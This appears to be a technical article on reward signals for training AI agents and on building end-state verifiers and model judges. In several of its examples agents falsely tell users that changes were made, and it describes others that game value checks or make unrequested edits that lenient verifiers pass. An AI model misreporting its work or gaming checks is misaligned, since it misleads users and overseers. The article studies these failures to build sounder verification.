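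A low-variance gradient can still be wrong, because a poor approximation can consistently point in the wrong direction. The pathwise method needs either the slope of the objective or a good substitute, as Voelcker and colleagues note, and a ticket site provides neither. The noisier method trains more slowly because, as Mohamed and colleagues explain, low-variance gradients allow larger steps.

### At most one bit per rollout

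Another way to measure the loss is to count how much information the reward carries. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the verdict on one rollout carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. The maximum is 1, at a success rate of 50 percent. At 2 percent it is only 0.14. A success is then worth 5.6 bits but turns up once in 50 rollouts, and each failure is worth 0.03 bits because everyone expected it.

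A demonstration, by contrast, provides a target for every token. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that supervised learning supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, while a policy gradient supplies a roughly fixed amount per attempt. In one of its mathematics experiments, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter, with 3 million trainable weights, had more than enough capacity to store this information, and training it worked as well as training all the model's weights.

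Toby Ord drew a more pessimistic conclusion in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that each token of text gives a model about 3 bits of information late in pre-training. An attempt that runs to 10,000 tokens before it is scored yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, and long agent tasks can take a million tokens. Ord adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the text on the internet has little value for any task.

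*bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares supervised learning with learning from a pass/fail reward at different success rates. If the model has probability *p* of giving the right answer, supervised learning can provide −log₂ *p* bits about that answer. This amount is largest when the model is least likely to be right, which is when a pass/fail reward provides almost no information. An untrained model learning to complete "The sky is" by trial and error would have to reject wrong words one at a time from a vocabulary of about 100,000.

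### How much the missing bits matter

These comparisons drew several replies, which *sft v rl* (2025) collects and tests in a simple mathematical model. Ahmad Beirami replied that most of the information in a demonstration's tokens has nothing to do with success. Whatever its length, a demonstration provides log₂(1/α) bits about how to succeed, where α is the chance that one of the model's own rollouts would have passed. At α = 2 percent, this is 5.6 bits, about 40 times the average from a rollout. At α = 0.1 percent, the ratio is nearly 900.

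The advantage disappears if the developer has to find the demonstration by running the agent. At a 2 percent success rate, finding one takes 50 rollouts on average, which lowers the yield to 0.11 bits per rollout. Demonstrations are therefore most valuable when they come from a person or a stronger model.

*sft v rl* argues that the gradient contains at most one bit of information about the right answer, even though it has an entry for every weight. Only the reward depends on the right answer, and multiplying it by a long list of numbers adds no information. But the proof assumes that the rollout is independent of the right answer. A software agent reads order records and error messages that do depend on it, so the bound limits what the reward contributes, not everything that could shape the update.

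In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can work while changing very little in a model. They trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a model with 7 billion weights. The model solved 91 percent of a set of school mathematics problems after reinforcement learning, and 83 percent when the same 13 numbers were trained on demonstrations. Their explanation is that over many samples, the features of an answer that lead to success correlate with the reward, while the accidental ones cancel out. A demonstration doesn't mark which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the incidental wording too. The researchers add that this family of models may have seen similar problems before, in which case a tiny adjustment may have been enough because the model could nearly solve them already.

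*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, generalises this view. The few bits in a reward all concern the task, so reinforcement learning can improve a model within tens of steps, but only if the model already succeeds reasonably often. The objection that rewards carry few bits is therefore strongest for tasks that the agent almost never completes.

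### Groups that carry no signal

In GRPO, rare success also makes it more likely that a group of rollouts provides no training signal, which happens when all of them pass or all fail. If rollouts of a task succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance of this in a group of eight is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 32 with no signal |
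|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | 85% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% | 19% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% | almost none |
| 90% | 0.47 | 43% | 3% |

These rates apply to single tasks, and an average over many tasks can be misleading. An agent that always passes half its tasks and always fails the other half averages 50 percent, but all its groups are zero-signal.

Such groups are common. *FALCA* (2026) reports identical rewards in about 66 percent of groups when training an agent for long web searches. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that most groups early in training contained only failures. Their untrained model tended to choose actions that changed little, such as repeating a step, and groups that failed because of this habit provided no gradient to correct it.

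When a hard task does produce a signal, that signal often depends on one lucky rollout. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the advantage of a lone success in a group of *n* is √(*n* − 1), so it dominates the group's gradient. At a 5 percent success rate, 83 percent of the groups of eight with any signal contain exactly one success.

### Why long tasks are worse

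Long tasks lower the success rate because errors accumulate. If a task needs 50 correct steps in a row and the agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it succeeds in 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7 percent of attempts. Yang and colleagues derive how many groups an agent would need, on average, to see its first success if its weights stayed fixed. With 50 steps and groups of eight, the formula gives:

| Reliability of each step | Success rate | Groups until the first success |
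|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 25 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | about 8,800 |

Real agents can often recover from a wrong click or a failed search, so the calculation exaggerates the effect for tasks that can still be completed after a mistake. It is more accurate for tasks where one mistake, such as sending money to the wrong customer, can't be undone.

### The success rates developers look for

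As a rule of thumb, several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum success rate of about 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2 percent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 73 percent in 64 rollouts and 92 percent in 128. One founder was wary of tasks with a zero success rate because they might be impossible, unless another person had solved them without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, since training on the easier ones can help the model solve the hardest.

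A developer might retire a task once the agent passes about 70 percent of the time. A likely reason is that harder tasks make better use of the same rollouts. The zero-signal problem doesn't explain the threshold, because at 70 percent only 6 percent of groups of eight lack a signal. But an agent that stayed at 70 percent would have less than one chance in 1,000 of passing 20 times in a row, so retiring tasks this early is better for developers who want new abilities than for those who want consistency.

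Difficulty also affects the budget. The interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 to build, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 for the computing power used to train on each task. Training on a task that never produces a signal can therefore cost more than discarding it.

### Larger groups

A developer can keep the pass/fail score and run more rollouts per task. To have a chance *c* of at least one success, Pu and colleagues recommend a group of about

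*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*).

An 80 percent chance of at least one success requires 32 rollouts at a success rate of 5 percent, 80 at 2 percent and about 1,600 at 0.1 percent. If the agent can never complete the task, no number of rollouts is enough.

They tried groups of 32 attempts in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications that an agent operates through 457 APIs. Tests of the end state served as the verifier. A model with 14 billion weights improved from 22.8 to 79.5 percent on the standard test tasks. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps. Later, most groups passed entirely, and the hardest tasks were the last that still provided a gradient. Leaving those tasks out of training lowered the final result by 6.0 points.

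With groups of eight, the model reached 63.1 percent. That run also used a quarter as many rollouts, so the 16.4-point gap combines the effects of group size and additional rollouts. Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal computation the most important missing check on their claim, and they ran each variant only once. The main run used 259,200 rollouts and about 2,690 GPU hours to train on 90 tasks.

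Another option is to run a larger pool of rollouts and keep only some of them. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which trains agents to use computers, picks a group that includes rollouts from both the upper and lower halves of the rewards. This recovers a signal that a small group would probably have missed. It also distorts the apparent success rate, so the update no longer matches the true gradient on average.

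### Choosing and ordering tasks

Selecting tasks by success rates measured before training, as in ThinkingBox, avoids many of these groups. In *sGPO*, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) applied this method to mathematics and science questions. They ran the untrained model eight times on each question, removed questions it solved more than 75 percent of the time, and kept a 10 percent sample of those it never solved. For the rest, they set the group size near 1/*p*, where *p* is the question's success rate, within a range of two to eight, and trained from easy to hard. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard training, and the method used 2.5 to 3.1 times less computation, including the initial measurement.

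The rule from Sudalairaj and colleagues aims for an average of one success per group, so many groups have none. With *p* = 1/8 and eight rollouts, 34 percent of groups fail entirely. They want the most learning per unit of computation, while the formula for larger groups is meant to keep hard tasks providing a learning signal. Their savings may not carry over in full to software agents. The method relies on rollouts using few resources compared with weight updates, but in the AppWorld run, generating rollouts used the most resources early in training.

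Selection can also discard useful tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of failing eight trial runs in a row, and the AppWorld result suggests such tasks are worth keeping. A curriculum, which orders tasks from easy to hard, postpones these tasks instead of discarding them, but the developer needs tasks at every level of difficulty and has to measure success rates again as the agent improves.

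Skipping zero-signal groups also keeps some broken verifiers from affecting training. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) generated puzzles and their verifiers automatically and gave a reward of 0 whenever a verifier crashed. A verifier that always crashed produced only groups of zeros, which the trainer skipped. This does not filter out a verifier that is wrong only some of the time.

### Starting from demonstrations

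If the agent almost never succeeds, a developer can first train it on successful rollouts from a stronger model. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with using reinforcement learning from the start. The comparison used two small models and covered software repair and web research, with 3,200 training tasks in each field. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

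| Training | Qwen3-8B, software | Qwen3-8B, research | Qwen3.5-9B, software | Qwen3.5-9B, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 15.9 | 20.2 | 58.4 | 46.2 |
| Demonstrations only | 21.5 | 24.2 | 57.9 | 48.2 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 24.4 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 49.4 |

Adding demonstrations to reinforcement learning helped the weaker model more, as expected from the information argument. Its software repair score rose by 8.5 points. The stronger model, which already solved more than half of those tasks, gained 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs.

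Training on demonstrations from a much larger model requires that model to produce a complete rollout for every task, and the developer discards the rollouts that fail. In software repair, the 9B model's own rollouts averaged 84 turns. Long demonstrations also pass through situations the smaller model would rarely reach by itself, so it may practise continuing from good positions but learn little about escaping from its own bad ones.

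Hou and colleagues therefore tested shorter demonstrations. When a whole group failed, the larger model picked a point in one of the failed rollouts and wrote three brief alternatives from there. The smaller model tried to finish the task three times from each, and the usual verifier scored the results. The smaller model then trained on the alternatives that had led to at least one success, with more weight on those that had succeeded more often. This method reached 25.7 and 61.2 percent in software repair, slightly above full demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. But each group treated this way can require nine more partial rollouts, and the software must be able to return to its exact state partway through a failed attempt.

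## How is the final state of a browser, an API or a file turned into a score?

Every method described so far needs a score, and someone has to write the program that computes it. The program starts running before the agent does, because it needs the original contents of the records to identify which changes the agent made.

### From reset to verdict

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains the procedure using the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The harness first loads a fixed set of records, in which the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. It then starts new copies of the tool servers for each rollout to keep rollouts separate. The agent questions the simulated guest and calls tools. When the conversation ends, the harness collects the records through commands that the agent never sees, runs the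 checks, and shuts the servers down, even after a crash.

In Microsoft's example of a failure, an agent looks up the booking and tells the guest it has added the request, but the list in the database is still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might pass this rollout. Such cases are common. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed rollouts from 12 models. In 80.9 percent of them, the agent had called at least one tool that changes records and had ended the conversation normally. In 67.2 percent, the last tool response also contained no error.

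The harness finds out what an agent changed by comparing snapshots, or copies of the records, from before and after the rollout. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It copies every database table both times and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified rows. It recognises a modified row by its primary key, the identifier that stays the same when other fields change.

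The checks then run on the end state and the differences. Write *s*₀ for the starting state, *s*₁ for the end state and τ for the rollout. In ThinkingBox, a program Δ written for the task extracts the changes *e*, and the verdict *V* is the product of all *m* checks:

*e* = Δ(*s*₀, *s*₁, τ)

*V* = *c*₁(*s*₁, *e*, τ) × *c*₂(*s*₁, *e*, τ) × … × *c*ₘ(*s*₁, *e*, τ)

The formula includes the rollout because 30 of the 507 tasks also have a check on the agent's final message. The other 477 are scored only on the records, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes. Li and colleagues accept this because judging every message with a language model would make the verdicts less repeatable.

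### The refund verifier in pseudocode

The four checks of the refund task fit into a short program. Here the customer's ticket has the number 77.

```
reset(payments, tickets, sheet)
before = snapshot(payments, tickets, sheet)
run(agent)
wait_until_idle(payments, tickets, sheet)
after = snapshot(payments, tickets, sheet)

d = diff(before, after, ignore = [generated ids, "updated_at"])

refund = {order: 1042, cents: 4000}
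solved = {ticket: 77, status: "open" -> "solved"}
log    = {order: 1042, amount: 40.00}

c1 = (d.added("refunds") == [refund])
c2 = (solved in d.modified("tickets"))
c3 = (d.added("sheet rows") == [log])
c4 = (d without refund, solved and log is empty)

reward = c1 * c2 * c3 * c4
```

The first check compares the whole list of new refunds, so a second refund makes it fail. The fourth check follows a rule that Pysklo and colleagues call the closed-world invariant. Any difference fails the task unless it matches something the task expects or concerns a field the developer has chosen to ignore.

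The verifier has to ignore some fields because a timestamp such as "updated_at" differs even between two perfect rollouts. But it can't detect damage to an ignored field, so a short ignore list is safer. The developer also has to include changes the software makes automatically in the list of expected changes. If the payment system marks an order as "refunded" whenever it issues a refund, the fourth check fails every correct rollout until the developer adds that change to the list.

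### APIs: the request and the record

A verifier for an API task could inspect the payload, which is the data in the agent's request, or the record the request produced. One agent might send the order number before the amount, and another might send it after. The API treats both payloads alike because the order of named fields has no meaning in JSON, the usual format, but a text comparison would mark them as different. Lists need more care because the order of passengers on a booking rarely matters, while the order of stops on a route does.

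An agent might also leave out the currency and let the API fill in dollars. The payload then lacks a field, but the record is complete. Abrich (2026) found such cases after deliberately editing correct runs for *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. WorkArena is a set of browser tasks in ServiceNow, a program for managing business requests. In nine of the edited WorkArena runs, the omitted field already had the right default value, so the verifier was right to pass them.

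A correct payload doesn't guarantee a correct record, either. In one ThinkingBox rollout, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for write access. The agent requested the right level of access for the right person, but the API rejected the request because the employee already had access to that application. The agent still told the employee that it had made the change. A check on the payload alone would have passed the request, but the verifier found 12 access records instead of the expected 13, and a support ticket was missing too.

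Records also contain values that the software generates at run time. If the reference solution created refund R-881 and the agent's rollout created R-902, a literal comparison would count one missing refund and one unwanted one. *StateForge* (2026), which generates training tasks for tool-using agents, therefore pairs up generated records before comparing their contents.

Retries are harder to judge. After a timeout, an agent can't tell whether its first request went through, so it may resend it. Some APIs ignore the repeat, while others issue a second refund. Abrich repeated the last write in the reference solutions of 16 AppWorld task templates, and the repeat added nothing to the database in 11 of them but did in the other five. A verifier that counted calls would penalise harmless retries, and one that only checked for a $40 refund would miss a double payment. Counting the resulting records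 avoids both errors.

### Browsers: the page and the record

A browser assembles a web page from several sources, and only some of them are in the database. A form shows whatever the agent has typed, even if the agent never submits it. A "Saved" message may come from the page's own code before the server has stored anything. The page can also be out of date and show a ticket as open after the server has marked it as solved.

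*ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface elements such as menus and date pickers, checks only what the agent has committed. Where the interface has an Apply, Save or OK button, the agent must press it for the right value to count. Each task also lists incorrect states close to the right one, which the verifier must reject. The target values stay inside the page's program, where the agent can't read them.

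*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) describes a series of increasingly strong ways to confirm that an agent has saved a record:

1. Look at the same screen after saving, and confirm that the form has closed without an error and the new value is visible.
2. Navigate away and reopen the record by its identifier, which exposes values that existed only in the form.
3. Read the record in a separate, read-only browser session, which exposes values that existed only in the agent's session.
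4. Read the record from the underlying system without going through a page at all.

In a training sandbox, the developer usually controls the database and can start with the fourth method. The weaker methods are for commercial software that offers no direct access.

A verifier that searches a page for an amount can also match part of a larger number. *Screenshots Are Not State* guards against finding "$500" inside "$5000". In the refund task, a search for "$40" would match "$400.00" and pass an agent that refunded $360 too much. Parsing the amount into a number and comparing it with 40 rejects that agent.

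Data that a verifier stores in the page can also be lost. WorkArena's verifier checks the saved values of the fields named in the task and relies on a script that sets a flag in the page when other fields are edited. Submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, it passed all 36 valid test runs that had filled in an extra field. A copy of the verifier that kept the flag outside the page fixed this problem. Comparing the complete saved record with the expected one would make the flag unnecessary.

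A click can start work that finishes later, so the verifier has to wait before checking the result. If it reads the ticket 50 milliseconds after the agent presses "Solve", it may still find the ticket open and fail a correct rollout. *ProgramDistill* (2026), which turns web applications into programming tasks, waits until the browser has no tracked requests in progress and the page's structure has not changed for 400 milliseconds. It waits at most 10 seconds, since some pages never stop updating. The server may still be working after the page stops changing, so if a payment system puts refunds in a queue, the verifier has to wait for the queue as well.

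### Spreadsheets: values, formulas and formatting

A spreadsheet cell can store both a formula and the last result a spreadsheet program computed from it. Agents often edit workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them. A cell with a correct formula then has no stored result, so a verifier that reads only values reads the cell as empty.

The verifier in *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) opens each workbook in Microsoft Excel, recalculates and saves it, and compares the answer cells with those of a reference workbook. The researchers also tried Python programs that evaluate formulas without Excel, but found them much slower on workbooks with many formulas and unable to handle all of Excel's functions. Recalculation adds a step that can fail. In a case from *SkillFlow* (2026), the verifier called a conversion program with an option it didn't recognise, so the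 check crashed before comparing anything.

After recalculation, the verifier needs rules for when two values count as the same. *SheetAlign* (2026) lists the rules of the comparison program it uses from *Spreadsheet-RL*. The program rounds numbers to two decimal places and treats text such as "40.00" as a number. It converts dates to Excel's internal day count and times to hours and minutes, and treats empty text as a missing value.

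Rules like these prevent many false failures, but rounding to two decimal places doesn't suit every cell. A commission rate of 8.4 percent, stored as 0.084, rounds to 0.08 and would pass as 8 percent, a difference of $80 on sales of $20,000. Rounding can also separate values that are almost equal, since 0.1249 becomes 0.12 and 0.1251 becomes 0.13. A tolerance chosen for each cell, such as half a cent for money and a much smaller number for rates, avoids both problems.

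The comparison covers only the target cells. An agent that fills them correctly but deletes a column elsewhere in the workbook still gets full marks, unless another check compares the remaining cells with the original.

A value comparison also can't distinguish a formula from a typed number. *SkillSpec* (2026) reproduces instructions that a language model revised for agents on a spreadsheet benchmark. Under the revised instructions, the agent should compute each formula's result in Python and write it as a plain number, leaving a formula only if nobody needs its computed value. This helps the agent pass a value check when its library can't calculate formulas, but it's bad for the owner of the refund log, because a typed total doesn't change when the next refund arrives.

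If the task requires a working formula, the verifier has to check for one. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents verifiers for 33 desktop applications. One of its tasks asks for a sales commission table, and the checks require that a cell contain an IF formula and that the formula evaluate to the right rate. They also test sales figures from the low, middle and high tiers. A stronger check would change one sales figure, recalculate, and see whether the commission changes to match.

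The same task asks for bold headers. A workbook stores formatting separately from values, so the bolding needs its own check. In tasks that don't mention formatting, comparing fonts and column widths would fail agents over differences that don't matter.

### Files: exact copies and parsed content

The strictest comparison of two files requires every byte to match. This works well for files that the agent should leave alone, where any difference is an unwanted change, but badly for files that the agent writes. Two JSON files with the same data can differ in spacing, and two copies of a workbook can differ because each records when it was saved.

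Verifiers therefore parse such files into a data structure and check the properties that matter. In another OpenComputer task, the agent arranges a piano melody for four instruments in the music editor MuseScore. The verifier reads the saved score and checks, among other things, that it has four parts and four measures, the requested dynamics, exactly four staccato marks and at least 52 notes. A complete arrangement has 52 notes (16 each for piano, violin and cello, and 4 for viola), but 52 wrong notes would also pass the note count check. Parsing removes irrelevant differences between files, but whoever writes the verifier still has to choose which properties to compare.

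Whoever writes the verifier also has to know where an application keeps its data. In a task for darktable, a photo editor, the agent correctly imported, tagged and rated three images. The verifier marked four of the ten checks as failed because it looked for the tags in the database file library.db, while the current version of darktable defines them in data.db. The query returned an error, and the verifier counted the error as a missing tag.

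Before reading the files, the OpenComputer harness tries to save any open work in applications where saving matters. An agent that makes every edit but doesn't save can therefore still pass, which makes the harness more lenient than ComponentBench. This is reasonable if the task is about the edits, but if the user asked for a saved file, the score misses the agent's failure to save it.

### Many valid routes, no unwanted changes

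End-state checks accept any sequence of actions that produces the right result. Microsoft describes a test that instead expects four tool calls in a fixed order. An agent that looked at the support ticket first, or skipped an unnecessary lookup, would fail that test even if it left every record correct.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to score conversational agents by the final state of the database. Its agents handle retail orders and airline bookings for a simulated customer. The reward is *r*(action) × *r*(output). *r*(action) is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that correct handling would produce. *r*(output) is 1 if the agent's replies contain the required information, such as 54.04 and 41.64 when a customer asks about two possible savings.

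The whole database must match, so an unrequested write also fails the task. Pysklo and colleagues state that τ-bench doesn't check for unrelated changes, but this is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' definition. ThinkingBox makes the same comparison using hashes (short fingerprints) of the final and expected databases, and if they differ, it lists the fields responsible.

Comparing the final database with an expected one only works if the task has one correct outcome. If a customer doesn't say which card should receive a refund, two good agents may choose different cards. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote their customers' instructions after watching trial runs, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguities. For the same reason, Li and colleagues left out workflows that could reasonably be resolved in several ways. This makes scoring reliable, but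 agents get no practice choosing between acceptable outcomes.

AppWorld, the set of simulated apps mentioned earlier, tests the changes the agent made instead of comparing the final database with a single expected one. In one task, the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. According to Abrich, the tests check which tables changed and that no existing request was edited or deleted, then use the recipient to match each new request to an expected share. Such tests can let unimportant details vary while still restricting what the agent may change.

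Abrich names the two parts of this job with terms from program specification. The postcondition is what the task must achieve, and the frame condition is what must stay the same. In the refund example, the first three checks test the postcondition and the fourth tests the frame condition. The first three also test part of the frame condition by requiring exactly one refund and one new row.

The frame condition is easier to get wrong. The dinner task has three unpaid shares, and an agent that sends one of the requests twice creates a fourth request. AppWorld's tests passed this duplicate because they matched requests by recipient, so two requests to the same coworker counted as one. Abrich added a check for exactly one new request per coworker, which rejected the duplicates and passed the correct runs.

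Many verifiers don't check a frame condition, which requires everything outside the task to stay unchanged. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its checks only confirm the requested state and would also pass an agent that created a second record or edited something unrelated. In one task in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused damage in 20 rollouts. In 18 of those, they left the status field alone and edited other fields, such as the description or the implementation plan. The benchmark's own check covered only the fields named in the goal and counted all 18 as successes, while a comparison of the whole state revealed the damage.

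The freedom of route extends to the interface an agent uses. In OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues used the same verifiers for agents that click through an application and for one that works from the command line. On 343 tasks that allow both, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 73.0 percent of the time with the screen and 67.2 percent with commands, but took less than a quarter of the time with commands.

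### Tasks that need intermediate snapshots

Some violations can't be detected from the final state. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might process a return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks company policy but produces the same database as a confirmed return. An agent might also overwrite a protected file and later restore it.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, use intermediate snapshots to catch such cases in a tutoring agent that manages a student's files, learning profile and reminders through 16 tools. In their method, State-Verified RL, the sandbox takes a snapshot before the rollout, after every tool call and at the end, and keeps an ordered record of events.

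In one of their tasks, the agent must write a three-day plan for reviewing statistical charts. The student's request omits the learning goal and the time available each day, so the agent must ask for both before it saves the plan. An agent that saved a plan first, asked afterwards and then corrected the file could reach the same end state, but the record of events would show the wrong order. The verifier tests only the order that matters for the task, so the agent can still recover from a failed call or read its sources in any order.

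The verifier also uses the snapshots to separate the agent's edits from the software's. When the agent logs a learning event, the software automatically updates parts of the student's profile. The verifier applies the same update rules to the snapshots to calculate the expected profile, and attributes any other difference to the agent. Logging an unrequested learning event is still a violation. In one rollout, the untrained model wrote an accurate handout on conditional probability and then logged a learning event, which updated the profile even though the student had submitted no work.

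A critical violation in any snapshot, such as an edit to a protected file or an unsupported change to the student's recorded mastery, sets the reward to zero. Otherwise, the reward combines the verifier's scores with a model judge's rating of the teaching material.

Trained with this reward and GRPO, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 51.47 to 80.74 percent on a separate set of 60 tasks. The number of rollouts that failed a required state check fell from 63 of 180 to 1. In the category that includes the study plan, successes rose from 0 to 16 out of 21 rollouts. The researchers didn't train a comparison model with end-state checks alone, so it's unknown how much the intermediate snapshots contributed. Snapshots also take storage and time at every call, and are worth having mainly where order or temporary changes matter.

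### Testing the verifier

A verifier is a program and can have bugs like any other. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent on an agent for graphical interfaces, sets a minimum test for every training task. If *R* is the verifier, *E*₀ the initial state and *E*\* the state after a reference solution, then

*R*(*E*₀) = 0 and *R*(*E*\*) = 1.

The first condition rejects tasks that are already complete at the start and verifiers that pass everything. The second rejects verifiers that fail everything, including many that check the wrong location, as the darktable verifier did.

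However, testing a verifier on only two states can miss errors. Suppose the refund verifier checks only that order 1042 has a refund of $40. It returns 0 at the start and 1 after the reference solution, so it meets both conditions, but it would also pass an agent that refunded every order in the shop. The *UI-Mate* report adds that the reference solution and the verifier can be based on the same misunderstanding of the task, in which case the verifier accepts a wrong solution. To make this less likely, one model builds the environment and the reference solution, and another writes the verifier from the task description without seeing how the first model produced the solution.

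A later refinement stage looks for the remaining errors. It first breaks the verdict into a result for each requirement, so that a wrong verdict can be traced to a particular check. It then adds two kinds of test state. A hard negative is a successful state with a plausible mistake introduced, and an alternative positive is a different but legitimate way to complete the task. For the refund, the tests might look like this:

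| Test state | Correct score | Meaning of a wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial records | 0 | The task is already done, or the verifier passes everything |
| Reference solution | 1 | The verifier can't recognise success |
| Hard negative: a second refund, on order 1043 | 0 | The verifier is too lenient |
| Alternative positive: the amount in the log reads "40", not "40.00" | 1 | The verifier is too strict |

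Real rollouts then expose problems that nobody thought to test, such as a shortcut that earns the reward or an application that stores a valid result in an unexpected form. The system can repair the verifier, the environment, the reference solution or an ambiguous instruction, within a fixed limit. After every repair, all the earlier tests must pass again. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right mistakes to test. *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests changes to websites, uses realistic mistakes, including a button that looks right but does nothing and an edit that removes an existing page.

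Wei and colleagues measured how much such testing helps. For OpenComputer, language models wrote a verifier for each application. A strong agent then attempted 450 easy tasks, and a model judge independently scored the same end states. The verifier and the judge disagreed on 159 tasks. The verifier was at fault in 76 of these, and an automatic repair process fixed 68 of them, mostly at the first attempt.

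On 120 other rollouts that people had labelled, the repairs raised the verifiers' agreement with the human verdict from 85.2 to 94.1 percent, or 113 of the 120. A model judge that worked from screenshots agreed with people on 95. In one case, the agent had typed "alpha beta" into a single spreadsheet cell instead of putting the words in two neighbouring cells. The two look almost the same on screen, so the judge could easily have been misled.

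So the judge that guided the repairs was less accurate than the verifiers it helped to repair. This can work because a disagreement only starts an investigation and doesn't settle which one is right. But the process can't find errors that the judge and the verifier share. And with only 120 tasks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 97 percent.

The finished benchmark has 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each. GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models tested, completing 68.3 percent of the tasks and passing 88.4 percent of the checks on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 64.4 percent of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 completed 58.8 percent, and the weakest model, with 8 billion weights, completed 5.7 percent. If the verifiers misjudge about one task in 17, as in the human comparison, the four-point gap between the top two models could partly reflect verifier errors.

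Wei and colleagues also removed 17 tasks that no program could score reliably. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, a program can check whether a file contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to check whether the arrow appears to connect them.

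## What can score a task when no program can read its result?

A model that can interpret images might be able to score tasks like the Draw.io diagram, which Wei and colleagues left out. Developers use such a model as a judge, instead of a program or alongside one, when a program can't reach or assess the result.

### Where programs run out

A verifier needs access to the software's data. The OpenComputer verifiers get it through browser debugging connections, LibreOffice's programming interface, saved files, and the small databases where many applications keep their settings. A closed application on another company's server may offer none of these. If the developer could only view the payment system in the refund task through a website, no program could query its table of refunds.

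Live websites also change between rollouts, and the developer can't reset them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists login walls, sold-out products and restaurants with no free table on the requested date. A check written on Monday for a particular item in a shopping cart may be impossible to pass on Tuesday. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program also has nothing to inspect when only a recording of the rollout remains.

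Other results are a matter of judgment. If an agent summarises a week of customer complaints, a program can count the words and search for order 1042, but it can't assess whether the summary is fair. Even for ordinary errands, it can be unclear what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues define it as whatever a reasonable user would consider done. They assume this user would accept $5.95 rounded to $6, but not a warranty that nobody asked for.

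### Four kinds of judge, and the refund

Model judges differ mainly in the evidence they receive. Suppose the payment system is closed, and the agent issues the refund, marks the ticket as solved and finishes in the spreadsheet.

| Judge | Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | The task and the last screen | The spreadsheet has a new row | The refund and the ticket, which are on other screens |
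| Whole rollout | All the screens and actions, and the agent's comments | The payment page confirmed $40 and the ticket page showed "solved" | A second refund from a repeated request, if no later screen shows it |
| Written rubric | Usually the same record, compared with a list of requirements | Each requirement separately, even in a long record | The same hidden changes, and anything missing from the list |
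| Acting judge | The record and the software as the agent left it | The refund and ticket status are still there after reopening the pages | Damage on pages it doesn't open |

The hardest thing to check for all four is that nothing else changed. A program can compare two snapshots of every record, but a judge would have to open every order and have a record of what it contained before. Rosset and colleagues' judge, the Universal Verifier, makes a separate pass through the rollout to look for side effects, such as extra items in a cart, but it can find only those that left a trace in the recording.

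The Universal Verifier writes its rubric from the task alone, before it receives the rollout. When one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the rollout, its criteria tended to fit what the agent had done. Rubrics written by models can also contain "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never stated. For example, a refund rubric that required an apology to the customer would fail a correct rollout that didn't include one. After writing the rubric, the verifier rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones.

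A judge that can take actions can gather evidence that the recording lacks. The judge in *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) proposes conditions for success, then checks them with system tools, application tools and the graphical interface. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restricts what counts as evidence. The agent's message that it has finished can suggest where to look, but only an observation of the result, such as a file read or a later screen, can confirm a requirement. The judge abstains if the evidence is insufficient.

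### How often judges are right

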